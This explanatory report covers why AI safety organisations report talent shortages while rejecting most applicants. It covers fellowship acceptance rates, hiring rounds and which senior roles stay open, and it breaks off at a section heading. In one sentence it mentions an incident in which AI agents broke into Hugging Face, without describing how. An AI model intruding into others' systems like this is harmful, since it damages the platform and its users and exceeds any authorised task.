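# Why AI safety has both a talent shortage and a surplus of rejected applicants

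## What does it mean to say that AI safety lacks people and turns people away?

AI safety is work to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence, such as humans losing control of powerful AI systems or using them to build weapons. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The count covers people at AI safety organisations, so it misses researchers elsewhere who spend part of their time on AI safety.

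In 2026 interviews about how people get into the field, several interviewees said that organisations need more people and receive hundreds of applications when they advertise a job, yet jobs stay open for months. They also said that the field takes seriously the possibility that little time remains, which makes each month of delay matter more. These observations are puzzling together because an employer with an urgent need and hundreds of candidates should be able to hire one of them.

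### Employers, jobs and the usual way in

The employers are nonprofits (research groups, think tanks and training programmes), safety and policy teams inside AI companies, government institutes, university groups, and the foundations that pay for much of the nonprofit work. One foundation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field.

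Technical researchers study how AI models behave and how to make them safer. Engineers build the software for that research, and security engineers protect AI systems from theft and intrusion. Policy staff write memos and reports, study the law, lobby, or advise officials. People called "generalists" do operations (contracts, payroll, recruitment) or field-building (running fellowships, matching candidates with employers, advising donors). Grantmakers decide which projects get money, and only a few dozen people in the world do this for AI safety. Research managers and heads of organisations work across these groups. For many of these jobs, employers also want "context", their term for knowledge of AI safety's ideas, organisations and debates.

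Someone entering AI safety research typically takes an introductory course, applies for a fellowship (a paid programme of a few months doing research under a mentor), and then looks for a job. Fellowships have become the default route for researchers, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish one in 2026. That is about twice the estimated size of the whole field a year earlier, so the field would have to triple to employ them all. Generalists have far fewer such programmes, and their most promising way in seems to be through personal connections.

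### Why vacancies and job seekers exist at the same time

Other employers have the same complaint. Munis (2026), in *‘It feels challenging to break through’*, reported that two-thirds of recruiters said qualified people had become harder to find, despite the number of applicants, while 80% of job seekers felt unprepared to find a job.

Economists have two main explanations for this. One is search friction, the time and money that buyers and sellers spend finding each other and agreeing on terms. Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides won the 2010 Nobel prize in economics for working out its consequences. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2010* (2010) explains that friction alone is enough to produce vacancies and unemployment at the same time.

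Suppose a job market has ten open posts for junior researchers and 200 job seekers, all of whom could do the work. If employers could recognise suitable people instantly, they would fill every post the same day, leaving no vacancies and 190 people without a job. Now suppose each search takes four months, because the employer has to advertise, read 200 applications, set tests, hold interviews and agree on pay. For those four months, there are ten vacancies and 200 people able to fill them. If employers open ten new posts each time they fill the last ten, there will always be ten vacancies, even though employers eventually fill every post.

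The other explanation is a mismatch, in which the available people lack the skills the jobs require or live in the wrong places. Suppose that in the same market, four of the ten posts are for research managers, and only three of the 200 people can manage research. Hiring is again instant. Six juniors and three managers start work, one manager's post stays empty, and 191 people have no job. If everyone applied for every post, the empty one also received 200 applications. Its employer could offer a higher salary and hire a manager from one of the other three organisations, but that organisation would then have the vacancy. Training 100 more juniors would raise the number of people without jobs to 291. Filling all ten posts requires a fourth manager, either recruited from outside or trained from among the juniors, and training takes time.

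Shimer (2005), in *Mismatch*, built a model of a whole economy on this principle. The model distributes workers and jobs at random across many small labour markets, each covering one occupation in one place. Workers in excess of the jobs in their market are unemployed, and jobs in excess of the workers are vacant. The economy as a whole has plenty of both, even though pay adjusts freely within each market and every possible match there forms at once. The model reproduced the way American vacancies rise as unemployment falls, but its job-finding rate responded to the ratio of vacancies to unemployed workers only about half as strongly as in the real data. Shimer uses steelworkers to illustrate the difference between mismatch and search. Former steelworkers who wait near a closed plant in case it reopens are mismatched, while those who move to another city to look for work as nurses are searching.

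Both can operate at once, and seeing vacancies next to job seekers doesn't show how much each contributes. In *Mismatch Unemployment* (2010), Şahin, Song and colleagues tried to measure how much mismatch contributed to the rise in US unemployment after 2006. They compared the occupations and industries where unemployed people were looking for work with those where an all-powerful planner would have sent them, and calculated how many fewer hires resulted from the difference. Mismatch accounted for at most a third of the rise, and they detected no contribution from geographic mismatch. The effect of mismatch was largest among college graduates. Nobody could yet repeat the exercise for AI safety, because it requires counts of vacancies and candidates for each kind of work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* still lists a reasonably reliable 2026 headcount among the missing data.

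There is some direct evidence of search friction in the field. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a widely used job board, also looks for candidates on behalf of other organisations. In an advertisement for one of its own jobs, 80,000 Hours (2026) said that roughly half the people eventually hired in those searches had never been in its large database of interested people.

When a job market has friction, someone who applies for more jobs helps employers fill them sooner but lowers every other applicant's chances, as the Academy's *Illustrated information* (2010) points out. Applicants don't consider either effect when deciding how much to search, so a market can have too much searching or too little.

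### Four things "shortage" can mean

When people say that AI safety is short of talent, they may mean that there are fewer candidates than jobs. In raw numbers, this is plainly false for advertised jobs with hundreds of applicants. They may mean that too few people have a given profile, like the missing research manager in the invented market. They may mean that the work needs more people, when the actual shortage is of jobs, because organisations lack the money, managers or plans to create them. Or the right person may have applied, but the employer can't distinguish them from the other candidates with enough confidence to make an offer.

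If posts are scarce, an organisation that received the money and management time for one more would quickly hire someone good. If people with the right profile are scarce, the new post would stay empty like the existing one. If employers cannot tell candidates apart, the organisation would have many plausible finalists and either choose among them almost at random or hesitate for months. The remedies differ as well. Publicity that attracts more applicants does not create posts, and it makes candidates harder to tell apart. It helps with a shortage of people with the right profile only when it reaches such people.

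The definition that 80,000 Hours gave in 2015 does not separate these cases. On that definition, a cause lacks a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. A cause can meet this condition even when it has no vacancies. The definition also assumes that the worker already has the talent. So AI safety can be "talent constrained" in this sense while employers turn almost everyone away, and the claim does not imply that a reader will be able to find a job in the field.

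### How the complaint arose

Many AI safety organisations, and many of their hiring habits, came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Its early members thought mainly about where to donate. The definition above comes from 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), which urged them to think more about work that money could not easily buy. One example was AI safety research. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million to the field, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it estimated would cover the remaining good proposals. Two university centres had raised large grants but might not find enough researchers to spend them on. 80,000 Hours argued that higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested.

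As the phrase "talent gap" spread, people took it to mean that talented people were in demand generally. In November 2018, 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* tried to correct this by arguing that fields lack specific skills. The more specific the need, the fewer people can meet it, so a gap may even be evidence that most people cannot easily contribute. A typical application process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire as the average would still accept only 3 to 30%. In a survey that year, several organisations had reported that neither money nor skills held them back, which is possible if the limit is management. Some posts that had been hard to fill a couple of years before were now attracting so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart. This suggests that in part of the field, the problem had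 already shifted from finding suitable people to choosing among them.

A few months later, in early 2019, an applicant writing under a pseudonym published *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) on the movement's online forum. The applicant had applied for 20 positions in twelve months and received no offer. The post lists the stage reached and the hours spent on each application, a total of about 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. One application, to a research programme, took 50 hours and ended in rejection after a second work test, a short exercise resembling the job. Two others took 32 hours each and ended only after work trials, in which the candidate does the job for a short period. The applicant abandoned three of the 20 applications, one of them over visa problems. Only four of the 20 processes paid anything for the applicant's time. The applicant, who had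 ranked 16th among some 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications, described the message the movement seemed to be sending as "Yeah, when we said that we need people, we meant capable people."

This is one person's record. The positions were in work on the long-term future, grantmaking and movement building, and only some had much to do with AI. A commenter who was also applying in 2018 spent at least 101 hours on applications and won a place on the research programme that had rejected the applicant. But according to the post, several other people with similar records had each applied for at least five jobs and been rejected every time, and other writers on the forum were still linking to the post in 2026. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a notice to the top of its 2015 article, saying that its use of "talent gaps" had caused confusion and that it was better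 to talk about specific skills.

The complaint came up again on the same forum in February 2026, when Nick asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* how a field that needs people could draw hundreds of applicants with elite credentials for each new role.

### The explanations on offer

People inside the field and outside it have proposed the following explanations, and more than one may be true.

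- Training programmes mostly produce junior researchers, while the posts that stay open call for experienced managers, operations staff or people who combine policy and technical skills.
- There are too few senior people to supervise more juniors. MATS, one of the largest AI safety research fellowships, drew this conclusion from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025.
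- Applications, tests and interviews reveal too little about who will do good work.
- Finding out whether an unproven candidate is good costs time and money, and no single employer has much reason to pay for knowledge that would benefit the others.
- Employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire.
- They favour people whom they or their colleagues already know.
- Jobs cluster in a few expensive cities, and visa and citizenship rules shut out many candidates.
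- Organisations cannot quickly turn donations into well-managed jobs.
- Suitable people never apply. *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating*, a set of slides by an 80,000 Hours adviser, suggests that some do not hear of the jobs and others wrongly assume that applying is not worth the effort.
- There is no real shortage, and employers with hundreds of good applicants can simply afford to be choosy.

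## How many people apply, and how many get in?

Nobody counts applications across AI safety as a whole. Figures exist for individual fellowships and job openings, but they are not all measured the same way. Some are shares of everyone who began an application, some are shares of those who finished one, and some are percentages without totals.

Fellowships publish more about their applicants than employers do. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) is the most detailed source and tracks applicants for the summer 2026 cohort through each step of selection. The largest programme, SPAR, pairs beginners with mentors for three months of remote research. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs it, gave its latest numbers when announcing a $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Pivotal, which runs a smaller fellowship, says programmes like its own accept between 1% and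 5% of applicants. ERA, a fellowship for young researchers working on threats to humanity's survival, has described one of its earlier summer rounds.

Most of the counts for jobs come from remarks by people who did the hiring, but two employers have described a whole hiring round. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes how Open Philanthropy hired research analysts. *From job posting to hire* (2026) covers a round at Mieux Donner, a French nonprofit that raises money for effective charities. Mieux Donner does not work on AI safety, but it came out of the effective altruism movement and recruits partly through the movement's job boards and directories.

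| Programme or job | Round | Taken | Out of | Figure from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS | summer 2022 | 33% | all applicants | MATS |
| MATS | summer 2025 | 4.3% | everyone who entered the first stage | MATS |
| MATS | summer 2025 | about 7% | those who completed every stage | MATS |
| MATS | summer 2026 | 126 offers (5.7%) | 2,203 applicants | MATS |
| SPAR | 2026 | well over 500 expected (at least 8%) | 6,000 applications | Kairos |
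| Pivotal | 2025–26 | 3% to 3.5% | no totals | Pivotal |
| ERA | an earlier summer | 31 (4.9%) | 631 applications | ERA |
| Many fellowships, not named | 2026 | below 3% | no totals | *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* |
| One special-projects job | 2026 | 1 post | 670 applications | interview with the employer |
| Five jobs at 80,000 Hours | up to 2025 | not stated | 91, 107, 110, 112 and 137 applicants | 80,000 Hours staff |
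| Adviser job at 80,000 Hours | up to 2025 | not stated | about 500 applicants, its record | 80,000 Hours staff, from memory |
| Research analysts at Open Philanthropy | 2018 | 5 hired | no total | Muehlhauser |
| Four roles at Mieux Donner | 2026 | 3 hired (0.7%) | 424 applications | Mieux Donner |

An employer that gets 100 to 700 applicants for one post hires at most 1% of them. Fellowships accept a higher share, mainly because each takes dozens of people at a time. Low hiring rates are also normal elsewhere. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism groups and events, once compared its hiring with that of companies using the recruitment software Ashby. The centre had hired 2% of its applicants, and the companies had hired 4% of theirs.

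Much of the field doesn't publish application numbers. The AI company Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its safety fellowship since early 2025, but there seems to be no public count of how many applied. There also seems to be no public count of applicants for safety jobs at AI companies or posts in government institutes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost no public information about what policy organisations need when they hire, and too little about foundations other than Coefficient Giving. The available numbers therefore come mostly from research fellowships and a few nonprofits close to effective altruism.

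### The summer 2026 round at MATS

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 40% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 36% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 67% |

A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and those with the best scores could apply to particular mentors. This second step removed 1,187 people, more than half of everyone who applied, before any mentor had looked at them. MATS says it made this cut intentionally, because it had let many people through the first screen and needed to shrink the pool to a size that mentors could review. Since the cutoff depended on mentors' capacity,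 the numbers do not show how many of the 1,187 would have been good enough.

Mentors thought 189 applicants were worth ranking. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. If it had accepted all 189, its acceptance rate would still have been only 8.6%.

The other 2,014 applicants were all rejected, but they varied widely. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts rejected people into four groups: near misses who would have got in if there had been more places, people who need more training first, people who chose the wrong track, and long shots who might not fit even after training. Many organisations send all four groups the same letter, and published acceptance rates don't distinguish between them either.

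The odds also varied by track within the programme. In the track for experimental work on AI models, 6.4% of applicants got an offer, compared with 3.8% in policy and strategy and 2.2% in computing infrastructure. (Applicants could choose several tracks, so these groups overlap.) SPAR applicants choose individual projects. There were more than 80 in autumn 2025, and the most popular drew 249 applications, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, which recommends trying less competitive projects.

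### Why a 4% acceptance rate is not a 4% chance

Unfinished applications explain part of the gap. MATS's acceptance rate for summer 2025 was 4.3% of everyone who started an application, or about 7% of those who finished one. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) lists 1,454 completed applications for that cohort, which implies about 100 places. If those places went to 4.3% of the people who started, about 2,400 people started and roughly 900 of them, more than a third, did not finish.

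Weak applications have the same effect, and they have become more common. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) says that its job board sent employers more low-quality candidates in 2025 than in 2024, although employers' median satisfaction with the board stayed at 8 out of 10. In the 2026 interviews about getting into the field, recruiters complained of machine-written applications and of CVs that matched the job advertisement too closely to be believable. Some applicants could not talk about the experience they had listed when they were on a call.

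Mieux Donner, a small employer in France, found signs of unedited AI text in about one in six applications, and fewer than 2% were AI text with nothing added. Of the 66 applications it marked down for this, 18 still passed the first stage. Removing all 66 from the total would raise the share of applicants it hired from 0.7% to 0.8%. This is one employer, and it could count only the AI text it noticed, but on its figures machine-written applications make little difference to the odds of being hired. Where it advertised mattered more, as 16% of applicants from a LinkedIn advertisement reached the main practical task, compared with 52% of those from a specialist job board.

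A single job opening can attract hundreds of real candidates even if most applications are worthless. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025) is a forum post by someone who had applied for about 25 jobs connected with effective altruism since January of that year. Each job had drawn hundreds of candidates, and one had drawn more than 1,200. A commenter replied that over 800 of the 1,200 were surely worthless, which would still leave up to 400 real candidates.

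Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round is better evidence that employers turn away strong people, because Muehlhauser describes the top of the pool. More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed committed to the organisation's mission. After three work tests and an interview, Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to a three-month trial. Twelve took part, and it hired four of them, plus one person whose tests were so good that it hired them without a trial. It therefore hired fewer than one in twenty of the applicants with very strong CVs. That round was eight years ago and for one kind of job, but a hiring manager in the 2026 interviews also reported routinely finding at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed qualified to go further straight away.

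Repeated applications, by contrast, make a person's chances better than the published rates suggest. One applicant described a season of fellowship applications in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) and advised putting effort into the MATS form, because most other fellowships ask similar questions and a polished answer can be reused nearly unchanged. For *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a small group pooled their rejection letters, which came from 20 organisations.

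Suppose 1,000 people each send 8 applications to programmes with 300 places in total. The programmes receive 8,000 applications and report an average acceptance rate of 300 ÷ 8,000, or 3.75%. But if the 300 places go to 300 different people, 30% of the applicants get in somewhere.

Thirty per cent is the upper limit, because some people will get more than one offer. If each of a person's eight applications had an independent 3.75% chance of success, about 26% of people would get at least one offer (1 − (1 − 0.0375)⁸). That share would approach 30% as people with more than one offer turned down the extras and programmes filled those places from their waiting lists.

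Real applicants are not equally strong. Let 250 of the 1,000 have a 12% chance with each application, and the other 750 a 1% chance. The average is still 3.75%. Now a strong applicant has a 64% chance of at least one offer, and a weak one about 8%. That still leaves 36% of the strong group, 90 people, with eight rejections each. They would have good reason to doubt that the field is short of talent, while the programmes could say, also correctly, that most strong applicants find a place. (If the programmes all look for the same things, someone who fails once is more likely to fail again, and the number with eight rejections would be higher.)

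The share of people who get in is unknown, because no source gives the number of applications a typical person sends. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates 2,000 to 2,500 fellows for 2026, which allows a rough guess. If their programmes accept 4% of applications on average, they received 50,000 to 62,500. If each person sent eight, there were between 6,000 and 8,000 applicants, and about a third of them got in.

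MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants may have improved or learned how to fill in the form, or people who came close the first time may be more likely to return. MATS could not separate these explanations because its form did not ask which earlier cohort people had applied to.

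### Is it getting harder to get in?

MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% to 4.3% in three years, a drop too large to be explained by how applicants are counted. MATS also became more selective about mentors, accepting all who applied for summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026. The Future Impact Group's fellowship was fairly easy for beginners to enter in 2023, but its acceptance rate has since fallen below 2%.

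MATS's leadership has said that its bar has risen with every cohort for four years, citing mentors' ratings, the jobs fellows go on to, and scores on a coding test. A critic answered that the typical fellow had become worse, and that by the end of the programme half of them could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. MATS disputed that figure but agreed that most of its mentors now look mainly for skill in carrying out research, usually in machine learning, and care less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. Both sides could be right, since the bar may have risen for research skill but fallen for understanding of AI risk.

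Pivotal's staff doubt that competition has increased much recently. They guess that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes stayed about the same for two years because the number of places grew along with interest in them. Pivotal had 15 places in 2024 and 38 in 2025. On this view, the best applicants have become more exceptional, but the weakest applicants who get in are about as good as before.

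It is unclear from MATS's figures whether competition for places has increased. Completed applications rose overall but fell twice across the five cohorts from summer 2024 to summer 2026, which drew 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210, according to MATS. The acceptance rate for summer 2026 was 5.7%, which is up from 4.3% in summer 2025 if the 2025 rate counts everyone who started an application, but down from 7% if it counts only those who finished one. MATS also replaced separate reviews by each mentor's group with a central process in 2026, so a "completed" application may no longer mean the same thing. The share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026, then dropped to 8% in summer 2026. However, the education levels listed for that last cohort add up to only 75%, so the drop may come from missing answers.

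The number of places has grown. MATS (2026) now runs three cohorts a year, up from two, which increases its places by half if the cohorts stay the same size. SPAR expected to accept a little over 200 people in autumn 2025, and Kairos now expects well over 500.

Yet SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, while a similar increase in its places took a year. Kairos says many of the new applicants mention recent developments such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and the incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also says many of the extra applications are weak, and the number of good ones has grown more slowly than the total.

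A programme's acceptance rate can fall without the bar rising. If a programme with 50 places receives 1,000 applications one year and 2,500 the next, and 100 are strong each year, its acceptance rate drops from 5% to 2% while a strong applicant's chances stay the same. The bar rises only when the number of good applicants grows faster than the number of places. For 2024 and 2025, Pivotal's account is at least as plausible as a steadily rising bar. The more recent surge at SPAR may have increased the number of good applicants per place, though probably by much less than the total suggests.

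### Programmes that leave places empty

Some fellowships reject nearly everyone who applies and still have empty places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, including at least a few of the 15 to 20 that prepare people for governance and policy work. It suggests this is because too few applicants meet the basic requirements. ERA, by contrast, was so impressed by its 631 applications that it took more fellows than it had planned.

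A low acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether more places would help a program. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, so a few more places could have gone to people whom mentors had already ranked. But a fellowship that can't fill its existing places wouldn't benefit from more.

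## Which roles stay open, and who is applying for them?

Most applicants to AI safety programmes want to do research, and many are early in their careers. Employers say the hardest posts to fill are those that involve managing others, running an organisation or leading work without guidance. This difference fits the mismatch explanation. But there are plenty of experienced managers and organisers outside AI safety. Employers usually want them to know the field and share its concerns as well, and few people meet all these requirements.

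### What applicants want to do and what employers advertise

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,683 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 (76%) chose experimental work on AI models as one of their research tracks. Fewer chose theory (687), policy and strategy (445), or technical governance (373). None of the tracks is for operations or management. Most applicants had no doctoral-level education, though the figures don't show how many had work experience.

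There is much less training for work outside research. People who run training programmes estimated in spring 2026 that about seven non-research fellowships would train roughly 300 people that year. Research fellowships had 2,000 to 2,500 places, so only about one fellow in eight was training for other work. Even those 300 included journalists, founders and people heading for government jobs.

Advertised jobs are more varied. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, by the same writer as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, analyses advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. The board's staff label each job with the main skills it requires. Research was a main skill for 43% of the jobs, policy for 24%, software engineering for 21%, operations and information security for 19% each, and management for 14%.

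These numbers count job advertisements and don't show which roles employers struggle to fill. An employer might fill a research post in three weeks and a management post in a year, and each would count as one advertisement. Many senior posts never appear on public job boards. The most direct evidence of scarcity would be how long vacancies last in each role, but there seem to be no public figures on this.

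*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a small personal project, collected the 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations had open on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title, such as director or chief of staff. Only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, even counting internships, fellowships and any job asking for two years' experience or less. The sample covers a small part of the field, but four openings are very few for the thousands of people finishing fellowships that year.

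### How good is the evidence for each shortage?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is the broadest review of the subject. It draws on posts and documents available in late April 2026, five interviews with senior operations staff, and conversations with others in the field. It concludes that AI safety is short of senior researchers, research managers, experienced operations staff, field-builders and grantmakers, and probably leaders.

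*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, whose writer had been around AI safety for only four months, also warns that much of its evidence comes from a few prolific writers, particularly at MATS and Coefficient Giving. Articles that seem to confirm each other may therefore share a source. For example, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists research managers, executives and founders as scarce. That list came from a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, whose views also feature heavily in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

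Surveys of employers draw on more people. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations named the people they had most trouble finding: good chiefs of staff (senior aides who take over part of a leader's work), people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill in two surveys, its own and one by a grantmaker.

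BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes interviews with managers who hire for research, policy and communications. BlueDot found that these managers most wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about the danger from AI. An engineer, for instance, should be able to turn vague requirements into a working system, and a research lead to choose the questions and methods. A policy lead should already have worked with government. The MATS interviews of late 2025 also found that employers wanted people who needed little supervision. BlueDot says the main barrier for capable newcomers is a lack of context, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it runs introductory courses on AI risk and recommends its own free 30-hour course as the remedy.

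The table compares what is known about applicants for each role with the evidence that the role is hard to fill.

| Role | Who applies | Evidence that it is hard to fill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads of operations, chiefs of staff, senior managers | Often hundreds of people, few with both experience and context | Two surveys of employers, plus interviews |
| Senior researchers and research managers | Many junior researchers | Several sets of interviews, no counts of vacancies |
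| Security specialists | No public figures | Many advertisements, but no data on how long posts stay open |
| People with technical and policy skills | Many with technical skills, few who know government | One survey on policy experience, a few interviews and unpublished data |
| Grantmakers | No public figures | Statements by grantmakers and their employers |
| Leaders and founders | No public figures | Mostly anecdote |

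Security is the clearest case of high demand without proof that candidates are scarce. In the job-board analysis, 49% of the 645 advertisements from AI companies had the information security label, while the totals imply about 12% for all other employers. The review found very few programmes that train people for this work within AI safety. But AI companies can also recruit from the ordinary cybersecurity industry, and how often they fail to do so is unknown. The review adds that AI models with strong hacking abilities, such as Claude Mythos, may change how much human security work is needed.

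In policy, the missing skill seems to be knowledge of how government works. People MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed or how officials made policy. Much of this is hard to learn without working in government, and some government jobs also require a particular citizenship. But MATS interviewed fewer people about policy than about technical work. The review's claim that employers need people with both technical and policy skills comes from unpublished data. The most thorough public account it found was from 2023.

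Policy employers may not require many years of experience. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey suggested that one to three years could be enough to become useful. Many people outside AI safety have that much, so the shortage is probably of people who also understand AI risk.

The evidence on AI safety grantmakers comes mainly from grantmakers themselves. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are 30 to 60 worldwide, and Coefficient Giving says it needs to add more as quickly as it can.

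The evidence on leaders is weaker still. The review cites anecdotal reports of a few organisations that had spent a long time looking for a leader, but it found no systematic data and no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. A shortage of leaders could be hard to see from outside. If an organisation can't find a suitable replacement for a departing director, a researcher may take over out of duty, and the vacancy disappears. The job-board analysis suggests that leading an organisation requires different skills from research. Of 349 advertisements for posts such as director or department head, 52% listed management and fewer than 9% listed research.

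### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

"Researcher" covers several kinds of work, and the supply of people differs for each. After interviewing 31 people in the field, MATS divided technical talent into three archetypes in 2024.

- **Connectors** develop new ideas about how AI might become dangerous or how to make it safe, and link theory to experiments. They often need years of reading and argument before their ideas are useful.
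- **Iterators** run experiments quickly, learn from the results and choose the next experiment. They can contribute early, usually within a research plan that somebody else has written.
- **Amplifiers** know enough about the research to take part in it, but are best at managing people and projects or communicating the results. Research managers are typical amplifiers.

The roles in demand depended on an organisation's size. Safety teams at AI companies had long lists of experiments waiting to be run, and most of these teams wanted experienced iterators. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators, because most had formed around one connector's ideas and had little need for a second. Once an organisation approached 20 staff, it needed amplifiers to manage the growing team.

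Even among people who wanted to do research, applicants did not match the open roles. MATS and similar programmes received many applications from aspiring connectors, but few organisations wanted to hire inexperienced ones. When asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, one interviewee replied that there were many such people but their ideas were often not very good.

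Some employers disagreed with parts of MATS's ranking. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, said that managers were then its most important hire. The role was hard to fill because the team wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering, enjoyed managing people and believed in its research plan. A MATS author replied that the two views were compatible, because each manager allows an organisation to take on five to ten iterators. An organisation can therefore need more iterators overall even when its most urgent need is a manager.

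According to the newer MATS interviews, employers still strongly preferred iterators in late 2025, and demand for amplifiers was growing. But most of the technical organisations interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the experimental work. The report's author said in a comment that AI companies already wanted iterators with exceptional research taste, meaning good judgement about which questions to pursue. This makes the outlook worse for junior researchers whose main skill is carrying out someone else's plan. It doesn't necessarily help aspiring connectors, since employers who want new ideas still look for people with a record of producing them.

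According to 80,000 Hours, research managers are in short supply because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. The job requires some familiarity with research but not great talent for it, and former project managers or executive coaches can do it well. Employers disagree about how much familiarity is enough. For *AI safety is maturing*, Linnik and Ismaili (2026) interviewed staff at AI safety organisations about hiring for operations, management and similar jobs. One said that even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research, while another said that a newcomer could learn what was needed in weeks.

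### Why hundreds of applicants can produce no hire

According to the review, employers filling senior operations posts mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". "Aligned" here means sharing the employer's concern about AI risk. A newcomer can care a great deal about AI risk and still know little about the organisations working on it, and Linnik and Ismaili suggest that hiring managers may mistake this missing context for a lack of commitment.

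80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers want both. Senior staff have to make decisions on a leader's behalf, and an organisation that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years may budget, take risks and choose partners differently from an ordinary charity. People also tend to work better and be happier when they believe in the mission. Finally, learning the field takes time, and busy colleagues are reluctant to teach it. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several years' less management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy.

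Many organisations have therefore promoted junior staff into senior posts, although training juniors takes up the time of senior people, who are also scarce. Grantmaking employers often make the same choice. A grantmaker told the review's writer that experienced outsiders don't always work out, and that hiring a committed young person and giving them time to learn is usually the better bet. (The grantmaker had also started young.)

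According to the review, organisations can usually hire finance and legal operations staff from outside the field, but they expect people who run programmes or recruit researchers to be familiar with it. Small organisations want some familiarity with the field in almost every operations post.

Suppose a charity advertises for a head of operations and gets 400 applications. One in five applicants has managed a growing organisation, which leaves 80. One in five of those is good enough at the job, which leaves 16. If one in ten of the 16 also knows AI safety well, the charity can expect between one and two suitable candidates.

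But experience and context probably aren't independent, because experienced people often have families and demanding jobs that leave less time for courses and conferences. If only one in 50 experienced applicants knows the field, the 16 here would include an average of 0.32 suitable candidates, and only about a quarter of such openings would attract even one, despite receiving 400 applications each. Doubling the number of applicants would help a little, while dropping the context requirement would leave 16 candidates.

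These numbers are invented, but people who run training programmes have described similar results. They estimated that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract zero to five, despite hundreds of applications. To count as qualified, an applicant needed general competence, a strong commitment to the mission and substantial context. The people making these estimates were launching a programme to train such applicants, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage.

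Several people told Linnik and Ismaili that their open hiring rounds had produced few applications, but the leader of a small research organisation said that hiring for operations was no longer among its main problems because the organisation had filled the post through a referral. Linnik and Ismaili had only seven interviews and one written response, mostly from organisations working on field-building and governance, and both were trying to enter the field themselves. Their interviews are better evidence that the shortage is uneven than of how large it is.

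Vague advertisements increase the number of unsuitable applicants. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of trying to get paid work in the field as a web designer. As a volunteer, Marais redesigned pages for one organisation and rebuilt a website for another, and had some promising leads but no confirmed contract. One commenter argued that the field should say it needs "highly skilled generalists" instead of just generalists.

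A hiring manager replied that this was difficult to put in an advertisement. The word "senior" would deter talented young people, and asking for "highly skilled" people would mostly test applicants' confidence. Asking for people who had already done the same job would exclude others who could do it. The manager could explain the requirement to trusted contacts and ask for referrals, but would then hire only from their own circle. Another commenter pointed out that a "chief of staff" might be a strategist in one organisation and an administrative assistant in another. Some rejected applicants therefore match the job as advertised but lack something the employer failed to describe.

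### Do employers overlook experienced people?

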